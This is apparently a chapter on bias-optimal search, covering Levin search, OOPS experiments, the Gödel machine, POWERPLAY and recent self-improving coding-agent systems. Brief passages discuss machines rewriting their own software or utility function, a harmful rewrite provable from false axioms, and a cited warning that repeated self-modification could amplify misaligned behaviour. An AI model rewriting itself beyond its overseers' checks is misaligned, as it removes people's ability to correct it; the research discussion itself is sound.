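The best-known method that comes close to this standard goes back to a two-page paper by Levin from 1973. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that he had found an algorithm for every search problem that is optimal up to a constant factor. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in another of his results, that every search problem reduces to a single one about tilings. Levin published both after he ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities and friends urged him to submit everything while he still could. Schmidhuber writes cautiously that the following procedure "may be" the one Levin had in mind:

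1. Set the time limit T to 1.
2. Run and test every program q for up to P(q) · T steps.
3. If none of them has solved the problem, double T and return to step 2.

An ideal machine could instead run all programs side by side, each at a speed proportional to its probability. This would be exactly bias-optimal, but the machine would have to keep every unfinished program in memory. Levin search avoids this by restarting the programs in each phase, which takes extra time.

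To see how much time, suppose a solution has probability P and needs t steps, including the test. Levin search finds it at the latest in the first phase where P · T exceeds t. In the phase before, the limit was T/2 and P · T/2 was at most t, so T is at most 2t/P. A phase with limit T takes no more than T steps, because the probabilities sum to at most 1. All phases together take at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + T < 2T ≤ 4t/P steps.

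If a program with prior probability P solves the problem in t steps, a bias-optimal searcher needs at most t/P steps to solve it. Levin search can need up to four times as many, so it is 4-bias-optimal. One factor of 2 comes from repeating earlier work, and the other comes from overshooting the necessary time limit.

Suppose the solution has probability P = 2⁻¹⁰ and needs t = 1,000 steps. The bound of 4t/P is then 4,096,000 steps. The search finds the solution in the phase with a budget of T = 2²⁰ steps, which lets the solution run for 1,024 steps. All phases up to and including this one take at most 2,097,151 steps. A solution that needed 1,025 steps would miss this phase and succeed in the next. The total could then reach 4,194,303 steps, slightly below the new bound of 4,198,400.

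If a program solves problems of size k in f(k) steps, Levin search solves them in at most 4f(k)/P steps. The factor 4/P doesn't depend on k, so the method is asymptotically optimal. But if P is 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits, as in the phases that define the Speed Prior, the factor for a 500-bit program is again more than 2⁵⁰⁰.

Levin expresses the same trade-off as a complexity measure, Kt. The Kt of a solution is the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ t over all programs that produce it, where t again includes the test. The search takes time of order 2^Kt, and in the example Kt is at most about 20. The search can therefore find a long proof before a short one, if a program of a few bits quickly prints the long proof and the short one is hard to find. Levin points out that Kt measures the difficulty of a single problem, such as finding a proof of Fermat's theorem, whereas the usual theory can only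 classify infinite families of problems.

The principle is also useful for small sets of candidates. Schmidhuber's example is a choice between depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which extends all paths together. Breadth-first search is often better, but it may need so much memory that the computer has to use its disk and slows down by a factor of 10,000. Running both methods, with half the time given to each, takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone.

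### OOPS

Levin search starts from the same probabilities for every problem, so it learns nothing from its successes. An earlier extension by Schmidhuber and colleagues raised the probability of each successful program at a fixed learning rate, which lowered the probability of all other programs, one of which may solve the next task. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) is Schmidhuber's attempt to use experience without this risk. It solves a series of tasks in a given order. Four features distinguish it from plain Levin search.

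OOPS builds a program one instruction at a time and executes each instruction immediately. It adds another only when execution reaches the end of the existing code. Once a program has solved a task, execution never reaches instructions added later, so they can't change the solution.

When OOPS solves a task, it freezes the successful program in memory that nothing can overwrite. Later programs can call the frozen code, or copy it elsewhere and edit the copy. A new task may therefore have a short, probable solution that reuses a long earlier one. Programs that don't refer to frozen code keep the probabilities they had before.

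For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent solver. It tests these only on the new task, because they already solve all the earlier ones. It spends the other half searching for a new program that solves every task so far. If old solutions are useless for the new task, OOPS takes about twice as long as a search that ignores them.

**Programs can change the search.** A program's first instructions can change the probabilities of those that follow, for instance by making all the instructions in an earlier solver more likely. This opening code competes for time like any other code, so OOPS looks for better ways of searching and for solutions in the same search.

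Real computers have limited memory, so OOPS has to undo whatever a failed program changed. It explores programs as a tree, in which each branch adds an instruction. It abandons a branch as soon as the branch's running time exceeds its probability times the time limit. For example, with 73 equally likely instructions and a limit of a million steps, a given two-instruction beginning has probability 1/5,329 and can use at most 187 steps. OOPS records the old value of every memory cell that a branch changes and restores only those cells. Restoring them takes about as long as running the branch.

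Schmidhuber concludes that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, with a factor of 2 each for dividing the time between the two searches, doubling the time limit and restoring memory. By the stricter count above, doubling the limit can add a factor of 4 instead of 2, which would make n 16. Neither figure includes hardware overhead, and Schmidhuber expects a total slowdown of less than 100 on ordinary computers. The difference between 8 and 16 is small compared with 1/P, which was over ten billion for the most important program in his experiment.

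### Sixty tasks in a row

The experiment ran on a personal computer at one to two million search time steps per second. OOPS used a programming language with 73 instructions, modelled on the compact language Forth. In the first 30 tasks, OOPS had to produce strings of k ones followed by k twos, written 1ᵏ2ᵏ. Task n required a program that worked for every k up to n.

The other 30 tasks were the Towers of Hanoi with up to 30 disks. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for k disks has 2ᵏ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program can still produce it. To move k disks, the program moves the top k − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the k − 1 back on top.

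| Solved so far | Total time steps | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 1ᵏ2ᵏ for k = 1 | 480,000 | under 1 second |
| up to k = 2 | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| up to k = 3 | 100 million | 1 minute |
| up to k = 5 | 3 billion | 1 hour |
| up to k = 30 | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days |
| Hanoi with up to 2 disks | 260 billion | more than 1 day |
| up to 3 disks | 541 billion | 3 days |
| up to 30 disks | 679 billion | 4 days |

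For k up to 5, OOPS kept extending its first program, which reached 26 instructions without becoming a general method. For k = 6, a new five-instruction program solved the task. It was recursive and worked for every k, so the remaining 24 string tasks took about 20 milliseconds. The program that first solved Hanoi with three disks was also general. In total, OOPS tested 94 billion program beginnings and executed 345 billion instructions. The whole experiment took only about 20 times as long as running the finished Hanoi solver on 30 disks, which took 33 billion steps.

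Schmidhuber reports that earlier learning programs had managed at most five disks and that planning programs tended to fail above 15. The planners' results aren't directly comparable with those of OOPS, because the planners searched among sequences of moves, which double in length with each added disk, while OOPS searched among programs and had instructions for recursion.

The Hanoi solver has ten instructions. The first three compute the number 2 and raise the probabilities of all instructions in the second frozen program, the general solver for 1ᵏ2ᵏ. The other seven solve the puzzle, and four of them are instructions whose probabilities were raised. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the last seven instructions without the first three had a probability of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

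Schmidhuber calculated from the probabilities, rather than measured, a resulting speed-up of "1000 or so", which is the difference between a few days and several years. In a comparison run without the string tasks, OOPS failed to get beyond three disks within a week, which is consistent with his calculation but doesn't confirm the factor.

### How much the experimenter contributed

Schmidhuber lists the knowledge he built into the experiment. Three of the instructions are small programs he wrote for defining procedures that call themselves with a counter reduced by one and stop at zero. Three others move a disk, exchange the roles of the first two pegs and exchange the roles of the last two. The last seven instructions of the Hanoi solver begin a procedure, exchange two pegs, call the procedure, move a disk, exchange two pegs, call the procedure again and end the definition. OOPS found the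 right order for these instructions, but Schmidhuber had already supplied nearly all the ideas in them.

He also made some instructions 74 times as likely as the others before the search began, and changed this selection by hand between the two sets of tasks. For Hanoi, the selection included all three instructions that let the final program exploit the earlier solver. Applying his rule for calculating probabilities to a search without this help gives the last figure in the table:

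| Route to the Hanoi solver | Probability with hand-set preferences | Probability with all instructions equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven instructions, no reuse | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ten instructions, reusing the 1ᵏ2ᵏ solver | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Reusing the earlier solver makes the solution about 2,000 times as probable if the experimenter sets the preferences by hand. Without those preferences, the reuse route is about 3,600 times less probable than the direct one, even with the earlier solver in memory. The thousandfold speed-up therefore needed both the earlier solution and the experimenter's preferences, which made OOPS likely to reuse it.

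A well-informed choice of instructions could have helped more than the training did. Schmidhuber calculates that if each of the seven essential instructions had a probability of 1/7, the solver's probability would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 13,000 times as high as in the experiment. OOPS could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without solving easier tasks first. But the language would no longer be universal, and choosing the instructions requires knowing the solution.

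The order of the tasks mattered too. Schmidhuber added the string tasks after an attempt at Hanoi alone had failed, hoping they would teach OOPS something about recursion. The first five string solutions didn't help OOPS find the general string solver. He acknowledges that a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the final task alone, and that OOPS doesn't invent useful intermediate tasks itself. The experiment shows, as he intended, that the mechanism works, but with one series of tasks and one set of preferences, it is weak evidence of how much OOPS would gain from experience in general.

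### A guarantee relative to the bias

Bias-optimality depends on P just as Bayes-optimality depends on the prior. Every distribution, even a poorly chosen one, has its own bias-optimal searcher. If a different programming language makes the solution 10 bits longer, Levin search may take 1,024 times as long.

A bad bias does less harm in Levin search than a dogmatic prior does in AIXI. A dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever trying the better action. Levin search eventually tests every program that the bias gives positive probability, so a bad bias delays the solution but can't prevent it. The search can keep testing programs because a failed test wastes only time.

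Under the "no free lunch" theorems, no search bias is better than another when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Schmidhuber argues that the theorems assume all problems in a finite set are equally likely, whereas the problems people care about are usually related to earlier ones. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from experience, but it doesn't show that a particular language or series of tasks will capture the relation.

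Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, calculates how much searching a better bias can save. The paper considers methods, such as Levin search and evolutionary algorithms, that learn about a program only from its score, which measures how much of a target sequence the program reproduces. In one example, the target encodes k hidden binary digits, and a program scores zero unless it gets all k right. For a random target, a method that sees only scores needs (2ᵏ + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 524,000 for 20 digits. A method that examines the target itself can calculate the digits from the target's first number, using a few operations per digit.

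Silva also proves a "conservation law" for these methods. Under strict conditions, the bits of knowledge built into the search plus the logarithm of the number of programs it must still test add up to at least about the length of the shortest program for the target. Each bit of built-in knowledge can therefore at most halve the remaining search. The conditions include that only one program generates the target and that the target is about as complex as the search space allows. The law concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical problems are this hard. It does suggest that dividing time more cleverly among blind tests can't remove the factor 1/P. To do better, one needs knowledge about the solution or a method that uses the problem's structure, and Silva shows that the structural method in his own system gains speed by missing some solutions.

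Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, he writes, and yet people proved Fermat's theorem, so they must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing. Since every wasted bit doubles the search time, their internal language would have to waste very few bits. He admits that this is only a feeling. It is still an open question, which he poses, whether a problem such as colouring graphs with three colours has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat tenfold on any infinite set of graphs. People could also have proved Fermat's theorem because they started with a bias that earlier solutions had already improved. Levin himself says that such proofs are the collective work of many people who have read a great many papers.

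A trained model can also supply the bias. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau et al., 2018) introduced Levin tree search, which uses a policy that gives each possible next step a probability. The search always continues from the state with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, where a state's probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The number of states it examines before reaching a solution is at most about the solution's ratio. If a solution is five steps away and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 1/2, the bound is 5 × 2⁵ = 160. If the policy instead chooses evenly among ten options at each step, the bound is 5 × 10⁵ = 500,000.

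*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies this method to language models. The steps are pieces of reasoning, and the model's probabilities guide the search. The guarantee again depends on these probabilities, so if the model gives a necessary step a very low probability, the search may take a very long time.

### Limits of OOPS

Experience can shorten the part of a solution that OOPS still has to find, but that part must be short. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit, might find an additional 200 bits of program within a minute, even if the program runs for 10²⁰ steps. With 300 additional bits, t/P rises to 2 × 10¹¹⁰ steps, and the same computer would need about 3 × 10²¹ years.

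As OOPS accumulates frozen programs, it needs longer code to single out the useful one, so Schmidhuber expects much of what it learns to be how to find and reuse its earlier programs. If OOPS happens to find the best possible solver for all future tasks, it cannot detect this and may waste up to three quarters of its later time searching for a faster one.

The guarantee also requires OOPS to undo the effects of every failed attempt, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a physical robot. Success must also be quick to test, because testing time counts toward each candidate's time limit. Schmidhuber therefore calls bias-optimality a "restricted notion of optimality" and gives the example of a robot whose behaviour may take its entire lifetime to evaluate.

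## Can bias-optimal search replace AIXI as a reinforcement learner?

Bias-optimal search can't replace AIXI on its own, because a policy's value depends on future rewards, so the agent can't test it quickly. Schmidhuber proposed using the search either to solve subtasks that it can check or to look for proofs about the future.

### Two boxes

Schmidhuber illustrates the difference between searching and learning with a simple example. In each trial, an agent may open one of two boxes and keep what it finds. In trial n, the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box holds 2ⁿ, but the agent doesn't know this in advance. The left box is better through trial 9, when it holds 900 francs and the right box holds 512. In trial 10, the right box is better, with 1,024 francs against 1,000.

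A search that tests policies on the first nine trials should return "always open the left box". The policy "open the left box nine times, then the right one" earns the same amount in those trials, so a search that favours short programs will pick "always open the left box", which is shorter. That choice costs only 24 francs in trial 10, but more than a million in trial 20.

A good reinforcement learner has to collect data on the payments, find the rule behind them and apply it to future trials. An agent that only opens the left box learns nothing about the right one. Opening the right box in the first three trials reveals payments of 2, 4 and 8 francs. This costs the agent 586 francs, which it recovers by trial 11 if it switches boxes at the right time. But the three payments also fit the rule n² − n + 2, which gives only 92 francs for trial 10. To choose between such rules, the agent needs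 a prior, as in Solomonoff's theory.

### A learner built from two searches

Schmidhuber's first proposal uses OOPS, his bias-optimal solver for series of tasks, twice. In each cycle the agent does the following:

1. For a fixed time, the first search looks for a better world model, which is a program that predicts percepts from past percepts and actions. Its n-th task is to beat the best predictor found so far.
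2. For another fixed time, the second search looks for a program that produces a sequence of actions. It tests each candidate by running it against the current world model, and its n-th task is to beat the highest predicted reward so far.
3. The agent carries out the next action of the best action program and starts a new cycle.

Both tasks have quick tests, because the agent can compare a predictor with the recorded history and run a plan in the model. In the example, the first search might find the rule "left pays 100n, right pays 2ⁿ". Over the first 20 trials, the model predicts 21,000 francs for always opening the left box and about 2.1 million for switching to the right box in trial 10, so the second search selects the plan that switches.

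Each search keeps the guarantee of OOPS. According to Schmidhuber, if a better predictor has probability P and takes t steps to create, run and test, the search finds it within about 8t/P steps. With P = 2⁻²⁰ and t = 1,000, this is 8.4 billion steps. An agent that searches for a better model for a million steps per cycle may therefore keep using the old one for 8,400 cycles. Testing also takes longer as the history grows.

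The learner as a whole has no such guarantee. Schmidhuber gives no bound on the reward it earns and no proof that it approaches the optimal policy. He concedes that it is "not necessarily the best way of spending limited time" in general reinforcement learning. There are several reasons for this:

- As with a trained network, planning tends to favour actions whose reward the model overestimates.
- AIXI values information because the environments in its mixture disagree. A single deterministic model leaves no uncertainty to resolve, so planning with it gives no credit for exploring.
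- Nothing shows that the fixed division of time between modelling and planning is a good one.

Schmidhuber also leaves open how far ahead the model should predict, and whether this horizon should grow with the agent's age, as he recommends for AIXI.

No improvement to the two searches could make the agent approach the optimum in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy can do so, and the agent's policy is computable because it runs for a fixed number of steps per cycle.

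### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. One part acts in the environment and can be any learning algorithm, including AIXItl. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher), the rewards and costs, the utility function, and what the user knows about the environment. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the machine's remaining life. The software can contain a description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text.

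The search for a rewrite works as follows:

1. In phase i, the machine runs every "proof technique" whose probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ · P steps each. A proof technique is a program that writes a proof and a candidate replacement for the machine's software.
2. The technique can only extend the proof by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed part of the machine's state. It therefore can't insert an invalid step.
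3. When the technique asks for a check, the machine tests whether the last line is a "target theorem". Such a theorem states that switching to the replacement at a given time has higher utility than continuing to search.
4. If it is, and that time hasn't passed, the machine hands control to the replacement.

Bias-optimal search suits this task because a proof is quick to check, even when it concerns a whole lifetime of behaviour. AIXItl and HSEARCH list proofs by length. Searching for programs that write proofs has an advantage over this method because a short program can write a long proof.

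If the proof searcher survives a rewrite, it can use OOPS to reuse successful techniques. A rewrite may also change the proof searcher, which is the main difference from AIXItl and HSEARCH, whose proof searchers are fixed. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that starts with AIXItl in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. AIXItl would first complete its enormous proof search. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that interrupting this search and pressing the lever is better.

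### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that can be stated formally, provided the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another rewrite later.

The proof is short because the target theorem already contains the comparison between the machine's two options, switching and continuing. The value of continuing accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later, so a proof that switching is better covers all of them.

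Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps to live and earns a reward of 1 per step. Rewrite A would raise this to 2 but remove the proof searcher. If the machine waits, it will find rewrite B after 300 steps and then earn 3 per step. Waiting therefore earns 300 + 2,100 = 2,400, while A earns 2,000, so the target theorem for A is false. If B would take 600 steps to find, waiting earns only 1,800 and A is better. If A keeps the searcher running at the same speed, switching to A is better in both cases, because the machine earns more until it finds B.

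The comparison also includes any changes the new software will make to itself. From this, Schmidhuber concludes that the design needs no separate levels for improving its method of improvement. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is better as measured by the old one.

"Globally optimal" therefore describes each rewrite, not the quality of the resulting policy. The optimality theorem holds even for a machine that never finds a target theorem and keeps its initial policy forever. With deterministic hardware, the machine's policy is computable, so Lattimore and Hutter's result applies to it too.

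### Axioms and proofs

The environment axioms play the role of AIXI's prior. They may allow all computable or even all limit-computable distributions, or they may describe a Markov process or a completely predictable world. The theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent, so they can be false, and the machine may then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. An axiom stating that any change in behaviour ends all reward would stop the machine from ever proving such a change useful, much as a dogmatic prior stops AIXI from exploring.

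The utility function matters just as much. In a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, Schmidhuber expects the machine to delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In another of his examples, a machine with a 100-year lifetime may spend the first ten years building faster hardware. If it receives no reward during those years, the new hardware must raise its yearly reward by more than about 11 per cent to increase its lifetime total.

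Schmidhuber also acknowledges that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites have no proof, and that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of the functions that programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite sets of inputs, while a machine with a limited life faces only finitely many events. He adds that the machine needs to prove only which option is better, without calculating the value of either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few steps needed to make the change.

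This reply doesn't address how long it takes to find the proof. Suppose the shortest useful proof technique has 20 instructions, each chosen from 73 equally likely ones, the number available in the OOPS experiment. Its probability is then about 5 × 10⁻³⁸, so the search doesn't run it for even one step until the time limit exceeds 10³⁷ steps. A search of that length would take about 600 billion years at 10¹⁸ steps per second.

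Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but not proved useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, giving a code-writing program a new testing tool may look like an obvious improvement and still confuse the program.

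*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the global optimality theorem to a self-improvement scheme for language models. The scheme needs an externally supplied axiom system and utility function, and the guarantee again covers only changes that come with a proof.

### POWERPLAY

Eight years after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber (2011) argued in *POWERPLAY* that people don't use universal solvers for all their problems because most real problems are too small. On these problems, the constant slowdowns that asymptotic theory ignores can outweigh any benefit, at least until a Gödel machine has rewritten itself for the first time.

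POWERPLAY gives up universal optimality and builds a practical solver step by step. It searches for pairs that consist of a new task and a change to the current solver. It accepts the first pair it finds for which

- the old solver can't do the new task,
- the changed solver can, and
- the changed solver can still do all earlier tasks.

A new task in POWERPLAY may also be to solve an old one faster or with less memory. POWERPLAY fills a gap in OOPS, which needs someone else to supply a useful series of tasks. The rule against forgetting could make each step slower than the last, because there are more old tasks to retest. To limit this, POWERPLAY can track which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that a change affects.

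The method is greedy because it always takes the task that is easiest to find and check. Schmidhuber admits that many easy tasks may delay the hard ones, at least for a time, and that the tasks the method invents may slow the search for solutions to problems people care about. Its guarantee covers only the skills the solver has already acquired, so it doesn't ensure that the solver is a good reinforcement learner.

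### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It consists of coding agents, each a Python program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. Since each agent's own program is also code, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself.

The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent. In each iteration it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its program. The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents are tested on 200.

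After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit files more precisely and to choose the best of several attempts. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

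The archive matters because improvement isn't steady. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored lower than their parents. Versions of the system that kept only the latest agent, or always used the original agent to write the changes, did worse. The improvements also helped when the agents ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the best one solved 59.5 per cent.

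This is good evidence that a program can usefully rewrite its own tools, but the rewrites have no guarantee like the Gödel machine's. A test score is only an estimate, and the system can repeat its tests, whereas a reinforcement learner has one life. The language model, the choice of parents and the archive also stay fixed. As in the Gödel machine, what counts as an improvement depends on the stated objective. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour.

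In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They therefore rate an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants, a measure that had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 6 of 20, while another passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. The second agent has the lower score, but its line passes 60 per cent of all tests, against 40 per cent for the first.

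Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how good an agent's line of descendants will become is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. These assumptions remove much of the original problem, in which the machine earns reward throughout a single life and proofs use up some of its time. The actual program also has only an estimate of how good the line will become.

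*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how an agent decides what to edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a time. The new system can also compare the agent's attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another lineage. On Polyglot, the share of tasks solved rose from 50.8 to about 93 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel method reached 77.9 per cent with the same language model and number of tests.

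| System | Language model in the tests | SWE-bench Verified tasks | Solved at the start | Solved by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley, longer run | GPT-5 mini | all 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the language models and task sets differ, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also points out for some of these results. Direct comparisons on 60 tasks are also imprecise. When Wang and colleagues ran the Darwin method under the same conditions as their own, it solved 32 tasks (53.3 per cent) and theirs solved 34. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Darwin method using 1,231 processor-hours and theirs 517. On the tasks in a related benchmark that it hadn't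 seen, the agent from the longer run solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for its ancestor, so part of its improvement carried over.

Other successors make more of the system editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its self-modifications, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. These changes bring the designs closer to the complete self-reference of the original Gödel machine, but they still rely on tests. Liu and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee that an edit is correct.

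### Tree search with a bound

Levin tree search ranks states by the ratio of depth to probability. It still has a guarantee, but only for the narrower problem of finding a sequence of steps to a recognisable goal.

Including depth in the cost keeps the search from getting stuck on an endless branch. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* describes a tree in which one branch is an endless chain of states, each with probability 1/2, and the other has a goal five steps down with probability 1/32. A search guided by probability alone would follow the chain forever. When the cost is depth divided by probability, a state k steps along the chain has cost 2k and the goal has cost 160, so the search goes about 80 steps along the chain before it reaches the goal.

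For a given policy, this leaves little room for improvement. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of states the search must examine when the goal's position is unknown. If every state has two equally likely successors and the goal is ten steps away, the lower bound is 930 of the tree's 1,023 states.

A large speedup requires information beyond the policy. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes an algorithm that starts a separate search from every state and divides the effort according to weights from a "rerooter", which rates how useful each state is as a new starting point. If the ordinary search takes time T and the rerooter picks out q good starting points, the new search can take as little as q times the q-th root of T, up to a constant factor. For example, finding a goal 20 binary choices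 away takes about a million steps, but with a good starting point halfway, two searches of about a thousand steps each are enough. The speedup is smaller when the rerooter is uncertain.

Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) learned such weights from data in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*. One version groups similar states, another estimates the remaining distance to the goal, and a third does both. They report the best training efficiency so far on the problems they tested, including complex ones where methods that generate explicit subgoals failed.

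These bounds apply to deterministic problems and limit the number of states searched. Levin tree search could therefore serve as the planner in a learner like Schmidhuber's if the world model is deterministic and the planner can recognise a good outcome. The bound would then cover the search within the model, but not errors in the model.

### Four designs compared

Bias-optimal search can therefore be part of a reinforcement learner, but unlike AIXI's mixture, it doesn't weigh all the environments that fit the history.

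| Design | Environments | Guarantee | What the guarantee ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | all lower semicomputable ones | highest average value under its prior; correct predictions along its own path if the true environment is in the class | all computing time; how well it does in a particular environment |
| AIXItl | the same mixture, with limits on the size and running time of candidate policies | claims at least as much reward as any rival within the limits that has a short enough proof | the cost of the proof search and of running all candidates; whether a higher claim means more reward |
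| OOPS-based learner | no class specified; its programs must be able to predict the environment | each of its two searches is nearly bias-optimal | the reward earned, exploration and the division of time between the searches |
| Gödel machine | whatever the axioms describe | each proved rewrite is better than waiting for another, according to the axioms and utility function | whether it will ever find a useful proof; whether the axioms are true |
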